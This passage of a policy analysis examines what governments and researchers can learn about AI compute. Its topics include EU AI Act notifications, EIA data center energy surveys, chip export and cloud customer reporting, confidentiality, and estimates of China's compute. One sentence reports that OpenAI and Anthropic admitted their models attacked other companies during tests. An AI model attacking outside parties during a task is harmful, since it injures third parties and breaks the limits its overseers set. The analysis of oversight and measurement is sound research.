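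The Commission must also publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets and other confidential business information. Article 52 sets no deadline for the list and doesn't require it to include FLOP figures. It isn't clear whether the Commission had published the list by December 2026.

Even a list of model names would help researchers. Suppose they estimate that a closed model's training compute is between 5 × 10^23 and 5 × 10^25 FLOP, a hundredfold range. If the model is on the list because it passed the 10^25 FLOP threshold, the lower end rises to 10^25 and the range shrinks to fivefold. The list would have to include the reason for each entry, though, because the Commission can also add models on other grounds. A model's absence would be weaker evidence that it fell below the threshold, since its developer might have won an exception or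 persuaded the Commission to withhold the name.

The list could soon be long. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in the regulatory news service MLex in April that tens of models would probably pass the threshold in the coming months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the 2023 threshold, but it hadn't committed to doing so.

Developers of smaller general-purpose models have reporting duties too. In Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the Commission explains that all developers must document their models for authorities or for companies that build on them. They must also publish a summary of their training content. The summary covers data, so a developer can comply without telling the public how much computation it used.

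Many companies hadn't published even a summary. On August 2, 2026, the Commission's AI Office, which enforces these rules, gained the power to fine developers. It sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as August 24, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives August 29. Mondaq reports that more than 30 of the recipients had neither published a summary nor joined the office's informal talks.

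Anyone can see that a public summary is missing, but a missing compute notification is much harder to spot because only the Commission knows who has sent one. Researchers' estimates could help the Commission find models that probably passed the threshold, even if the estimates are too rough to confirm it.

The Commission has been slower to decide how developers should measure energy use. Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*, cites an internal document that lists a method for estimating energy consumption as a low priority. Without a common method, two developers could report very different figures for the same work, for example because only one of them counts idle machines and cooling.

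### Electricity

American utilities report their electricity sales to EIA, the federal energy statistics agency, but those reports don't show how much went to data centers. Grist's *Data centers’ electricity use is soaring* explains that surveys of utilities usually divide customers only into residential, commercial, industrial and transportation.

Researchers have tried to fill the gap with their own estimates. Grist describes a Harvard-led study that located 403 hyperscale data centers and used their estimated power capacity to calculate that they consume about 82 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year, or 2% of American electricity. The study estimated that the 142 sites it included in Virginia used about 15% of the electricity sold in the state. Dominion, the state's largest electricity seller, has estimated that data centers bought 28% of what its Virginia subsidiary sold last year.

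The two percentages have different denominators, since other utilities also sell electricity in Virginia, and data centers may be concentrated in Dominion's area. Still, the difference suggests that 82 TWh is too low an estimate for all data centers. The study left out smaller data centers and hyperscale sites that couldn't be verified, and Grist calls the figure a likely undercount.

The government's own researchers also rely on models. In Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026) start with shipments of computing equipment, estimate how much electricity each device uses in a year, and simulate the cooling. Their central estimate is that data centers will use 649 TWh in 2030, or 11.8% of American electricity, with scenarios from 9.5% to 15.3%.

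Some of that range comes from uncertainty about equipment that companies haven't bought yet, which no survey can remove. But the researchers also can't check their starting point against a national total from electricity meters. They are in much the same position as Epoch AI, which has to work forward from chip sales.

On November 27, 2026, EIA proposed a remedy, an annual survey of every American data center with at least 1 MW of IT capacity (Voltgrid News, *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey*, 2026). That capacity is enough for only about 690 H100s. The first survey, in 2027, would cover 2026. EIA expects 1,400 responses, each taking about 8.7 hours, at a total cost to companies of $1.16 million. That is about $830 per response, less than 3% of the price of one Blackwell chip, so the cost of responding is a weak argument against the survey.

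A company couldn't avoid the survey by dividing a site into small buildings. According to 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, the survey's definition includes campuses whose buildings share power and cooling.

EIA hasn't said in the proposal whether companies would have to respond, which could matter more than any of the questions. If 140 of the 1,400 operators refused, the response rate would be 90%. But if those 140 ran the largest sites and used half the electricity, the survey would miss half of the electricity use it was supposed to measure.

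In a March 2026 letter published by Elizabeth Warren's Senate office, senators asked the EIA for mandatory annual reporting, including each large user's hourly, annual and peak consumption. EIA (2026) replied that it planned to develop a mandatory survey after voluntary trials in Texas, Washington state, and the area around Northern Virginia and Washington, DC. It had identified 196 companies with data centers in these places and asked each to report on at least one data center.

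EIA had reason to be cautious. In 2024 it used emergency powers to survey cryptocurrency miners, which also run large computing sites. It stopped after two mining companies sued, calling the survey rushed and invasive, according to Reuters' *US will roll out pilot surveys to track energy use by data centers*. The new survey should be easier to defend in court because its slower process includes trials and a public comment period.

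Two other measures would collect data from utilities instead of data center operators. 商傳媒 reports that on December 1 Congress passed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which, if it became law, would make EIA add computing sites to its existing Form 861 survey. If both surveys go ahead, EIA could compare the electricity use that operators report with the sales that utilities report.

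商傳媒 also reports that the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission has approved a plan for utilities to list customers of 50 MW or more in a register of large loads. At a peak PUE of 1.4, a site just under 50 MW could run about 17,000 Blackwells. The register would therefore miss some sites that matter to export enforcement, where the threshold is equivalent to about 750 H100s.

None of these records would necessarily reveal computing capacity, which also depends on the chips. EIA told Warren that its trials included questions about servers, but it didn't specify whether these covered chip type. If the national survey omits chip type, researchers will learn much more about a data center's power than about its computing capacity.

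### Chip exports and cloud customers

BIS has some of the best records of where chips go in license applications, which the Commerce Department keeps confidential, and in the new monthly reports on license-free shipments. Researchers have to use customs codes to estimate chip flows that BIS can partly see in these filings.

The monthly reports would be more useful if the importing country kept matching records, which Malaysia's planned disclosure rule for data centers could provide. If American sellers reported shipping 10,000 chips to Malaysian sites and the sites declared only 8,000, officials would know to look for the other 2,000, which might be in transit, in storage or in China. The two governments would have to share their records with each other to find such a gap, but they wouldn't have to make them public.

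Cloud providers could report on their users in a similar way. The Commerce Department proposed customer-identification rules in 2024 that would be a start, but they are still not in force. Heim and colleagues argue that providers could go further and help regulators find large training runs.

Privacy is the obvious objection to collecting names, payment details and internet addresses from every foreign customer. Most of the data would be about people who will never train an advanced model, and anyone who stole the data could learn which journalists, activists or small companies use a particular service.

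Requiring providers to report only their large customers would avoid most of this. At $2 an hour each, renting 750 H100s costs about $1.1 million a month, far more than individuals and most small businesses spend. The provider would report each large customer's name, its approximate computing use and perhaps the kind of workload.

Large customers would still have a commercial objection. Google, Microsoft and Amazon sell computing to companies that compete with them in AI, and a reporting duty would give these providers a reason to watch those competitors more closely. Limiting the reports to information the provider already needs for billing would help, but a regulator would then learn less about what the chips were doing.

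A customer could also stay under the threshold by renting from several providers. If the limit were 750 H100s, a customer could rent 400 from each of three providers, for a total of 1,200, and no provider would have to report it. The regulator would need reports on contracts below the threshold to catch this, which would bring back some of the privacy problem. Splitting contracts matters less for very large training runs, because they work best on chips in one cluster.

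### How the records stay secret

The law that authorizes data collection can also require that the data stay confidential. EIA would publish its survey results only as totals, under the Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act of 2018. Companies are probably more willing to answer honestly when they know competitors won't see their answers, so publishing individual responses could make the totals less accurate.

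The AI Act keeps documents that developers give to authorities confidential. According to Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, an unofficial copy of that part of the law, this applies to any information that authorities obtain from developers of models with systemic risk, "including trade secrets". These documents contain most of what a researcher would want. Because the confidentiality covers the whole file, a developer doesn't have to show that publishing its FLOP total would cause harm.

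Trade secrets can also limit a duty to publish, as with the Commission's list of models. A developer could reasonably argue that the number of chips or the training method is a trade secret, but it would be much harder to argue this about the name of a model it sells to the public.

Sometimes officials choose not to name companies. The Commission confirmed that it had sent requests to more than 30 companies in August but didn't at first identify them. *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, by the Swiss news agency AWP, later identified OpenAI and Anthropic as companies from which the Commission wanted information. Both had admitted that their models attacked other companies during tests.

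Securities law, by contrast, makes disclosures public, because a prospectus is meant to inform investors. Anthropic had to publish its compute spending when it prepared to sell shares, and SpaceX's filing disclosed what Anthropic pays it each month. Companies can evidently reveal a good deal about their computing when the law requires it, although neither filing gives the number of chips.

### The case for withholding

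Some of the information could help an attacker. Reuters reports that EIA's first questions covered whether data centers have backup power and what fuel it uses. A public list of sites without backup would help someone planning sabotage. The security argument is weak for a site's annual electricity use, especially if the site is already visible in satellite images and its owner has announced it. An agency can withhold the sensitive answers and publish the rest.

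Competition is a better reason to protect detailed data. A large training run tends to draw fairly steady power for weeks, while the power used to serve customers rises and falls during the day. Hourly readings from a single site could therefore show competitors when a developer started training a new model and how long it took, whereas an annual figure would not.

Shipment records could also help a foreign government learn which companies in its region have the most advanced chips, or help a smuggler work out which buyers attract little attention. These are good reasons to keep individual transactions secret, but less convincing reasons to withhold national totals, which don't identify individual buyers when a country has many.

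### What governments could publish

The simplest compromise is to publish the data after a delay. A training start date that is valuable to competitors now may be worthless to them a year later. But delay makes capacity figures much less useful. Global 8-bit computing power grew about 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, so a total published a year late would have shown only 38% of what existed by then.

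Information about models loses less value with delay. If a model took more than 10^25 FLOP to train, that will still be true a year later. Researchers could use old notifications to check their methods, even if the developer has since replaced the model.

Governments can publish regional totals sooner, but these don't always hide individual companies' figures. Suppose a state has three operators, using 400 MW, 90 MW and 10 MW, and the government publishes the total of 500 MW. The operator using 90 MW can subtract its own use and conclude that the largest uses at most 410 MW, which is within 3% of the true figure. If the government withholds that state's total but publishes the national total and every other state's, anyone can calculate the missing figure by subtraction, so the government has to withhold at least one more state's total.

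Whether a state total reveals a company's use depends on how many companies it covers, not how many sites. If two companies owned nearly all of Virginia's 142 hyperscale data centers, each could estimate the other's use by subtracting its own from the state total.

Chip exports are an extreme case. Export researchers most want to know how many AI chips go to China. But Nvidia designs every H200, so an exact count of H200 exports to China would reveal its sales there. Combining all AI chips into one total would do little to hide those sales, because Nvidia is so much larger than its competitors.

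Governments could help researchers by publishing ranges instead of exact figures. BIS could report that between 100,000 and 300,000 H200s had reached China in a given year, which would let researchers estimate roughly how important legal sales were compared with smuggling. Nvidia's competitors would learn less from that range than they already do when Nvidia announces revenue for a particular chip. For models, the Commission could publish how many notifications it had received in each compute range, such as 1 to 3 × 10^25 FLOP, without naming anyone.

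Governments could also use confidential data to check public estimates. Epoch AI believes 80% of its cooling model's estimates of IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. If EIA collected IT power in its survey, Epoch AI could submit its estimates for a few dozen American sites, and EIA could publish only the share that fell within that range. If that share were 50%, users would know to widen the intervals. EIA would have to limit repeat submissions, because someone who changed one estimate at a time could work out the true value for each site.

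Secure access would let approved researchers work with individual records on an agency's own computers. They could count chips by both owner and location, which they can't do with totals. Agency staff would check the results before they left the agency.

Other researchers would need access to the same records to check the work, and the agency would decide who gets access. A researcher who also advises investors or AI companies could be tempted to use the records in that work. Linking a shipment to the building where the chips run would require both electricity data, which EIA would hold, and shipment reports, which BIS holds. The agencies would have to share their files, and the confidentiality rules that protect those files might not allow it.

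## Which governance questions cannot be answered from public data?

Epoch AI's 90% interval for chips smuggled into China is very wide, at 290,000 to 1.6 million H100 equivalents (H100e), but it includes a central estimate, and new evidence such as another indictment could narrow it. A lower bound is less informative. C4ADS found about 540 restricted chips identified by name in shipping records, which leaves open whether the total was a thousand or a million. For some questions, public data doesn't even give a useful bound, because the visible evidence would look much the same whether the true figure was very small or very large.

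Answering several of the questions below requires subtracting the known part from an estimated total, which magnifies relative error. If the world has 18 to 22 million H100e and researchers have accounted for 19 million, the remainder could be from zero to 3 million.

### How far have export controls reduced compute available to Chinese developers?

Public data is not enough to determine how much export controls have reduced the computing capacity available to Chinese developers. That requires knowing both the capacity they can use now, for which public data gives only an imprecise figure, and the capacity they would have had without the controls, for which it gives none.

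The fullest attempt at the first number is ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which adds up four sources:

| Source | Median, H100e | Range, H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Chips rented remotely | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

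ChinaTalk is most confident in its figure for legal imports, because the sellers are public companies. Huawei accounts for about 700,000 H100e of the Chinese-made chips, and nine smaller designers for the other 200,000. ChinaTalk doubts that all these chips perform to their specifications.

The smuggling estimate can change quickly. ChinaTalk raised its median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e after news of the Supermicro case broke. For 2024, ChinaTalk counted all 140,000 chips in the CNAS estimate as H100s, which gives them about a third more computing power than Epoch AI does.

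Remote rentals are the largest and least certain item. ChinaTalk estimated the size of known projects, such as a ByteDance-Oracle cluster in Malaysia, then scaled that total up to allow for undiscovered rentals. It also asked all four major American cloud providers what share of their computing served Chinese companies, and none would say.

*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* starts with the computing power left over after American laboratories have rented theirs, and estimates that Chinese companies could be using 670,000 to 9 million H100e of it. Adding ChinaTalk's other three items gives a total of 2.5 to 10.8 million. The top of that range is hard to believe, because it would be more than half of the roughly 20 million H100e sold worldwide by the end of 2025, and the article gives a figure near the bottom as more likely.

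ChinaTalk's range for the total runs almost exactly from the sum of the four low ends to the sum of the four high ends. If the four errors are independent, they are unlikely to all be in the same direction, and a 90% interval would be closer to 2.2 to 4.0 million. The wider range is still safer to use because the intervals for smuggling and rentals depend heavily on guesses.

A second ChinaTalk article estimated how much computing China would need to train and serve its models, and also got about 2.8 million H100e. The agreement is encouraging because the analysts compared results only after finishing, but with ranges this wide, such a close match is partly luck. ChinaTalk is confident in the figure only to within a factor of ten and writes that "the answer is unknowable for any tight ranges".

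The share of the total inside China is easier to check. The first three items add up to 1.8 million H100e, or 9% of the 20 million, close to the 10% that Epoch AI estimated from customs and production data. A reader of ChinaTalk's article pointed to a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI computing power at 1,590,000 petaFLOP/s at the end of 2025. That equals about 1.6 million H100e if the figure refers to 16-bit arithmetic, or about 0.8 million if it refers to 8-bit.

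Some apparent disagreements come from different definitions of China's total compute. Epoch AI's central estimate of smuggled chips, 660,000 H100e, is about a third of the Chinese total it uses, while ChinaTalk's estimate of 452,000 is 16% of its own total. Epoch AI's total leaves out rented chips.

Even an exact total of Chinese developers' computing capacity wouldn't show how much the export controls reduced it. Suppose they have 2.8 million H100e. If they would have had 3.5 million without the controls, the controls reduced their capacity by 20%, but if they would have had 7 million, the controls reduced it by 60%.

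One part of the effect is fairly easy to estimate. Chinese companies spent almost $18 billion on H20s, which gave them about 220,000 H100e. At $25,000 per chip, the same money would have bought 720,000 H200s, each equal to one H100e. This comparison overstates the loss for inference, because the H20 has fast memory and, according to ChinaTalk, may serve models better than an H100 does.

Even a better count of today's chips can't show what would have happened without US export controls, because that depends on choices nobody had to make. Chinese companies might have spent far more on Nvidia chips, or Nvidia might have been unable to meet their demand. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips when they can get them, so they might also have bought fewer from Huawei. But Huawei might have made more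 chips if the United States hadn't also restricted the machines used to manufacture them. China's own limits on H20 and H200 imports complicate the comparison further.

The most useful records would be Nvidia's orders from Chinese customers before and after each export control rule, along with the license applications that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rejected. These would show how many chips customers tried to buy but couldn't. They would leave out orders that customers never placed because they expected a refusal, so researchers could bound the rules' effect more tightly but still couldn't measure it.

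### How many models, including unreleased ones, exceed a legal threshold?

For the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP, the ideal record would list every training run above that amount, along with whether the developer released the model. Researchers can find a minimum number of such runs by counting the released models whose entire 90% interval for training compute is above the threshold, such as Grok 4.

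A company's hardware limits how many large training runs it can complete, but this maximum is far too high to be useful. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.74 million H100 chips at the end of 2025. Running for a year at 40% utilization in 16-bit arithmetic, they would perform about 2.2 × 10^28 operations. If OpenAI used half of that for research and development, it could complete about 1,100 training runs of 10^25 FLOP. If a tenth of the research and development computing went to final training runs, the maximum would fall to about 110. That tenth would cover only two runs the size of Grok 4's.

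Better modeling of hardware or spending can't show how a developer divided its computing among runs. Test scores don't help either, because outsiders can't test a model that its developer hasn't released. The number of models above a compute threshold also depends on what qualifies as a separate model. A base model above the threshold with five variants could count as one model or six.

Developers' own training logs would answer the question. The European Commission receives part of this information in mandatory notices from developers, but those notices may not cover every model used only internally.

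Cloud providers could supply a second record by measuring how much computing each large job uses. This record would miss companies that train on their own chips, unless the rules also applied to them. Heim and colleagues propose including these companies so that they can't avoid oversight by classing their computing as internal.

### Could a large cluster exist that no public source records?

One question is whether a cluster of 100,000 H100e could be running without appearing in any announcement, permit, satellite survey or news report. According to Epoch AI, the largest known data center was about that size in September 2024. At 40% utilization, such a cluster could perform 10^25 operations in three days and match the training compute of Grok 4 in about five months.

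Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that its map of data centers covered 45% of the world's AI computing capacity. If the world had 20 million H100e, 11 million would be off the map:

20 million × (1 − 0.45) = 11 million H100e

The unmapped computing power is enough for 110 such clusters, so one cluster would be only 0.9% of it. That share would still be between 0.7% and 2.3% if coverage were anywhere in Epoch AI's interval of 30% to 78%.

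The calculation is only an illustration, because the 20 million figure covers chips sold by the end of 2025. If sales have kept growing at the rate given in Epoch AI's *AI chips* and the stock is now about 40 million H100e, 22 million H100e would be unmapped, and the cluster would be less than 0.5% of that.

These figures show that public totals can't rule out a completely unrecorded cluster, but not that one exists, since a site missing from Epoch AI's map may still appear in a local permit or newspaper. To detect the cluster by subtraction, researchers would need to know the world's stock to within 0.5%. Epoch AI's count of Nvidia's Blackwell chips was 460,000 below the company's own figure, a difference equal to more than eleven such clusters.

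Searching for the building directly works better, but efficient chips make it harder to find. A Blackwell cluster with the computing power of 100,000 H100 equivalents would need only about 83 MW of IT power, small enough that it could be missing from Epoch AI's map. At the efficiency of Huawei's Horinger site, the same computing power would need about 210 MW, so the cluster would be easier to find.

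Federal Reserve staff (2026) charted Epoch AI's cluster data and described its figures for China as lower bounds, because coverage is limited and the country's computing infrastructure is opaque. They left China out of their chart of planned clusters.

Electricity meter readings for every large site would reveal most hidden clusters, especially if chip owners also had to report where their chips were. The proposed American survey of data centers would help within the United States, but a foreign government that wanted to hide a cluster would control the relevant records.

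### How many cloud customers rent enough chips to train a frontier model?

"Enough" could mean very different numbers of chips. Training a model with 10^25 FLOP in 100 days takes about 2,900 H100s at 40% utilization in 16-bit arithmetic. Matching Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP in the same time takes about 145,000.

At least three companies rent enough compute for the larger run: OpenAI, Anthropic and, since its deal with SpaceX began in October 2026, Google. A rough maximum for the number of other customers comes from Epoch AI's estimate that about 16 million H100e were running worldwide at the end of 2025. Subtracting the 6.1 million used by the five largest developers leaves about 10 million, which could supply 68 other customers with 145,000 H100e each, or about 3,400 with 2,900 each.

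The true numbers at any one time must be much lower, because much of that capacity, such as the chips Meta uses for advertising, was never for rent. However, three customers could use the same chips in turn for 100 days each in one year, so more customers could rent enough at some point in the year than at any one time.

Better estimates of cloud revenue wouldn't answer this question, because the same revenue could come from a few very large customers or thousands of small ones. Company accounts identify only the largest customers. At $2 per H100e per hour, a customer could have rented about 46,000 H100e from CoreWeave in early 2026, far more than it would need to cross the European threshold, and still made up less than 10% of CoreWeave's revenue.

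Cloud providers' billing records contain most of the data needed to count how many customers rent more than 3,000, 30,000 or 145,000 H100e. A regulator would have to combine the records across providers and identify subsidiaries that belong to the same company. It could then publish the counts without naming any customers. Heim and colleagues argue that rules aimed at frontier developers would cover only a fairly small group of customers, which is plausible, but they don't give a count.

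### How much compute goes to AI systems doing AI research?

Public data barely narrows down what share of a developer's computing power goes to AI agents doing work that its own researchers would otherwise do. That share could show how far the company has automated the development of its next models. Anthropic, for example, spent roughly $6 billion on training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026, and agents doing research could account for almost none of it or most of it.

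Epoch AI's estimates of the chips available to each developer can't narrow the range because they combine research, training and inference. Anthropic's claim that Claude writes more than 90% of contributions to the company's code can't narrow it either, because a few lines of code can start either a short test or a training run that lasts for weeks.

Token counts give some sense of scale. Meta's employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month. If prompts were short, a model with 100 billion active parameters would have needed about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP to process them, around 1% of what Meta Superintelligence Labs' estimated one million H100e could perform in a month at 40% utilization. Most of Meta's employees aren't AI researchers, so the compute their agents used directly for AI research was probably smaller still.

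Agents can also start experiments, which may use far more computing than the agents themselves. Suppose a laboratory spends 2% of its research computing on running agents, 60% on experiments that agents start and 38% on experiments that people start. Agents then account for 2% or 62% of the computing, depending on whether the experiments they start are included.

Outsiders can't use modeling to determine whether a person or an AI agent started an experiment, because it uses the same chips in the same way in either case. Even the cloud provider might not be able to tell. Heim and colleagues list several open research problems, including finding more properties of AI development that providers can measure and making it harder for customers to disguise their workloads. Solving these would help a provider recognize a training run, but probably wouldn't show whether a person or an agent had ordered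 it.

A developer could record how much of its computing AI agents use and how much goes to experiments the agents start. Large clusters use scheduling software to assign jobs to chips, and the developer could label each job by whether a person or an agent started it. It could then publish both figures as percentages. Someone would still have to decide how to label an experiment that an agent designed and a person approved.

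### Which countries' users consume inference?

This question is about the people and businesses that use AI models, wherever the chips are. Many clusters are available remotely, as Pilz and colleagues point out, so a user in Brazil may get answers from a data center in Texas.

Public data doesn't provide a good bound on most countries' token counts. China's statistics bureau has published a national count, but it isn't clear how it treats foreign users of Chinese models or Chinese users of foreign models.

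User numbers can even put countries in the wrong order. Suppose 80% of a service's users are in country A and 20% are in country B. If the users in B mostly run coding agents and each use ten times as much computing, B accounts for 71% of the inference:

(0.2 × 10) ÷ (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 10) ≈ 71%

Business customers add another problem, because their own customers may be in other countries. If a German company used an American model to answer questions from customers in Brazil, the AI company's billing records would show Germany, and only the German company would know where its customers were.

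AI companies could report the chip time they used for customers in each country, based on billing addresses and approximate internet locations. Large business customers would have to add a similar breakdown of their own users. National totals would reveal little about individuals, but people who hide their location or buy access through a reseller could be counted in the wrong country.

### How much precision does policy need?

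Some of these questions may not require better data, because governments rarely need exact figures. A rough estimate is enough if every value in its range leads to the same decision.

Some differences are so large that they would remain even if the estimates were far off. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and about 1% as much in 2028 if it can't get foreign memory. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's output even if it smuggled in ten times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as its entire domestic supply that year.

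People can take this reasoning too far. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* claims that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 wouldn't bring it to half of Nvidia's. This is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's figures. Huawei sold about 530,000 H100 equivalents in 2025, so a hundredfold increase would be 53 million, roughly what Nvidia would sell in 2027 if its sales kept growing 2.5-fold a year. The gap is still very large, since a tenfold increase would bring Huawei to only about a tenth of Nvidia's sales.

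Rough figures are probably enough for deciding whether to let China buy three million H200s. The chips would add 3 million H100e to China's estimated 2.8 million. That would be a 167% increase if the true total is 1.8 million and a 63% increase if it is 4.8 million. Either way, the sale would greatly increase China's computing capacity. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that it would provide more capacity than China could produce domestically until at least 2028. People can still disagree about whether to allow the sale, but a more exact count is unlikely to change their minds.

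Rough figures are not enough for a government to judge whether a particular sale to China would take chips away from American customers. The Institute for Progress, another American think tank, notes that a BIS rule raises this question but gives no method for answering it. The institute proposes counting a sale as a diversion if it delays American orders or takes up manufacturing capacity that would otherwise be used for comparable or better chips for American buyers.

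Suppose Nvidia can make a million chips in a quarter and wants to sell 100,000 of them to China. The sale delays nobody if its other customers want 900,000 chips, but if they want a million, every chip sent to China leaves another customer waiting. An 11% difference in demand therefore determines whether the sale delays other customers. Epoch AI's interval for Nvidia's H100 and H200 sales in one quarter of 2024 extended about 17% either way, even though completed sales are easier to estimate than unfilled orders.

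BIS could ask Nvidia for data on its unfilled orders, customers' requested delivery dates, and reserved manufacturing capacity. Nvidia must already keep most of this information to run its business, and BIS could use it to decide on a license without publishing it.
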